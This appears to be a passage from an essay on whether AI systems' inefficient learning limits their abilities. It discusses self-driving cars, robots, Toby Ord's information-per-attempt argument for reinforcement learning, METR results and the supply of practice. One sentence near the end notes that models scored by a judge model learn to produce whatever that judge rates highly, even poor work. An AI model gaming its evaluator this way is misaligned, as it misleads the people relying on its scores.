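
A rough calculation shows why nobody puts such a system in a car. If the onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, a thousand times as much is 16 terabytes, which would take 200 data-center chips with 80 gigabytes each. At 700 watts per chip, they would draw 140 kilowatts, about nine times what an electric car uses to cruise at 60 miles an hour. The car can't safely rely on a distant data center instead, because the connection might fail. A company can train one driving model for its whole fleet, but each car has to carry its own computer. Energy efficiency therefore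 sets a conditional ceiling for self-driving cars that it doesn't set for chatbots.

It is less clear whether that ceiling explains the slow progress. A company could test this by connecting a huge model in a data center to a few cars on a closed track and giving it 30 hours of practice. If it learned as a teenager does, size would be the obstacle, and cheaper chips would eventually remove it. If it failed, that would support Byrnes's view that the right learning method is missing. Failures such as those with school buses seem to have more to do with rare situations than with memory, but a larger model might also handle rare situations better.

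### Robots

Robots have the same problem with expensive failures, and they also have to practice in real time. AlphaStar got its 13,300 years of play in 44 days. To gain that much physical experience in the same time, a company would need about 110,000 robots working day and night, along with people to repair them and put everything back in place after each attempt.

Simulation avoids this problem when the simulator is accurate. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, a small racing drone, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It learned from 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation, plus a little real flight data to correct the simulator's errors. Drone racing suits this method because the physics of drone flight is well understood and lap times are easy to measure.

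Handling objects is much harder to simulate. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, using about 13,000 years of simulated practice. An ordinary program worked out which turns to make, and the hand only had to carry them out. It solved the hardest scrambles 20 percent of the time and otherwise dropped the cube or got stuck. AlphaStar had almost the same amount of practice and outplayed almost everyone at a complex strategy game. The amount of experience alone can't explain this large difference in results, which came from the task and the simulator.

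General-purpose robots face a wider range of objects than a single cube, and their success is often harder to measure. A computer can check whether a drone passed through a gate, but how to score a folded shirt or a tidy kitchen is less obvious. Companies have collected many of their demonstrations by having people operate robots by remote control, which takes as long as doing the work.

### What a model learns from each attempt

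Toby Ord gave a general reason to expect trouble outside mathematics and games. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), he argues that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model only a thousandth to a millionth as much to learn from as an hour of pretraining.

In pretraining, a model predicts every token and learns something from each one. At a loss of 1.97, each token gives the model about 2.8 bits of new information. In simple reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer and finds out only whether it was right, which is at most one bit. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, that is about 2,800 times less information than pretraining would give over the same number of tokens, and for a task that takes a million tokens, it is about 2.8 million times less.

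One bit is also the best case, when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits on average. At a success rate of 1 in 100, this is only 0.08 bits. Developers can keep the rate near one half by choosing suitable tasks, but as models improve, suitable tasks get longer and each bit costs more.

AlphaGo Zero shows both the strength and the weakness of the argument. The results of its 4.9 million games would fit in about 600 kilobytes, and it still became the best Go player in the world. But it didn't learn only from wins and losses. It also searched ahead at every move, then trained its network to choose the moves the search had ranked highest. In effect, it used computation to get a training signal for each move instead of one bit per game. The value function that Sutskever described would do something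 similar for language models.

Some bits also improve a model's abilities more than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is which of several equally good words a writer happened to use. One bit indicating that the model's program works may help more than thousands of bits of that kind. Ord's ratio is therefore a good guide to how much information training supplies, but it doesn't reliably show how much ability the model gains.

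In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord looked at ability more directly, using OpenAI's published test results. He found that letting a model reason for 100 times as long improved its scores about as much as training it with 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases in training at first because they started with very little reinforcement learning. If it begins at a ten-thousandth of the computation used in pretraining, a 10,000-fold increase makes the two equal. A second 10,000-fold increase would take as much computation as 10,000 pretraining runs. Ord concluded that most later gains from this approach would have to come from longer reasoning, which customers pay for each time they use a model.

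Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. A task that needs a long, expensive chain of reasoning this year may be cheap in two years, even if the newest abilities always cost a lot.

Progress since then hasn't slowed as one might have expected from Ord's figures. METR estimates the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model fails half the time. Its estimate for the best public models rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks. The algorithm for 3-SAT took 14 million tokens, which fits Ord's prediction that gains would come from longer reasoning. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, that is $700, a small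 sum for a famous result. Better pretraining, which his calculation didn't cover, also helped in 2026. Ord may well be right that each attempt provides little information, but companies have still made progress on tasks whose answers they can check.

### Work without quick or clear feedback

Nobody can check a business strategy with a program. Where feedback is slow or depends on judgment, each bit in Ord's calculation also takes a lot of someone's time.

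METR's November 2026 update included some tasks of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a small sample of tasks, and METR found that models are improving on work that is hard to score. But the contrast with their success at mathematics is striking, since designing a good test seems much easier than settling a problem that experts had worked on for decades without success.

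Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They still call AI a transformative technology, and expect its effects on society to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. That expectation is about the speed of change, and would hold even if there were no limit to what AI could do. The gap in performance is more relevant to AI's abilities, because it is roughly what one would expect if systems that learn slowly do well only with plenty of feedback.

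Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that tests overstate what models can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time at OpenAI and Google with the lengths extrapolated from METR's results. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of the gap probably comes from how each company defines a task and counts success, but it is hard to explain a gap this large that way alone. The companies' employees also give their models messier work than the tasks in tests.

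This gap may not last. Skills that models learn from checkable tasks may carry over to other work, just as practice at proving theorems can make a person more careful in an argument about politics. Developers can also train a model to imitate human judges and use it to score other models' answers. This provides more feedback, but the models being scored learn to produce whatever the judge model rates highly, including poor business strategies if it scores those well.

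### The supply of experience

Whether an efficiency gap creates a ceiling depends on how much of the resource a developer can obtain, and in these cases the supply of experience varies much more than the gap does. Suppose a person masters a skill in 10,000 hours, and an AI system needs 1,000 times as much practice, or 10 million hours:

| Where the system practices | Practice gained per day | Time to reach 10 million hours |
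|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies of a game at 100 times normal speed | 2.4 million hours | 4 days |
| 1,000 robots working day and night | 24,000 hours | 14 months |
| 100 office jobs, eight hours a day | 800 hours | 34 years |

The gap is the same in every row, but it hardly matters in the game, while it makes training the robots slow and expensive. In the office jobs it acts as a conditional ceiling, because the work would change long before the training ended. Improving sample efficiency tenfold, or finding a thousand such jobs instead of a hundred, would cut the 34 years to about three and a half, which might be short enough.

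More copies don't always help, because some learning has to happen in sequence. If a system must wait a year for the result of one decision before it knows what to try next, it will learn a lot about that decision by running a million copies. But it can't learn how the second decision turns out until the year after. AlphaGo Zero could improve its play through hundreds of thousands of small updates in three days because each round of games took so little time. Someone running a company gets perhaps a few dozen rounds in a career, and people manage to learn from them partly because they bring so much knowledge from elsewhere.

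Famous victories are a biased sample for judging how often wasteful methods succeed, because people remember systems like Deep Blue for winning. A 2021 contest had programs play NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game that computers can simulate quickly and score automatically. No entry came close to finishing it, and programs with hand-written rules beat those that used reinforcement learning. General Motors stopped funding Cruise, its robotaxi company, in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021, partly because it couldn't get enough data.

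AI has also succeeded in some areas where these conditions were not met. No program can check whether an essay is well written, but language models learned to write fluently by imitating trillions of words that people had already written. A large archive of human work can evidently replace both simulated practice and automatic checking, at least up to the level of the people who made it. Such archives help much more with essays and code than with negotiation or nursing, where little of what skilled people do is written down.

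These seven well-known cases can't provide a fair success rate, because that would require choosing the tasks before knowing which ones machines would master, and counting failures as carefully as successes. But in several of them, a machine at least matched the best human players despite an efficiency gap of a hundredfold or more. This refutes the claim that a large gap always implies a ceiling on performance.
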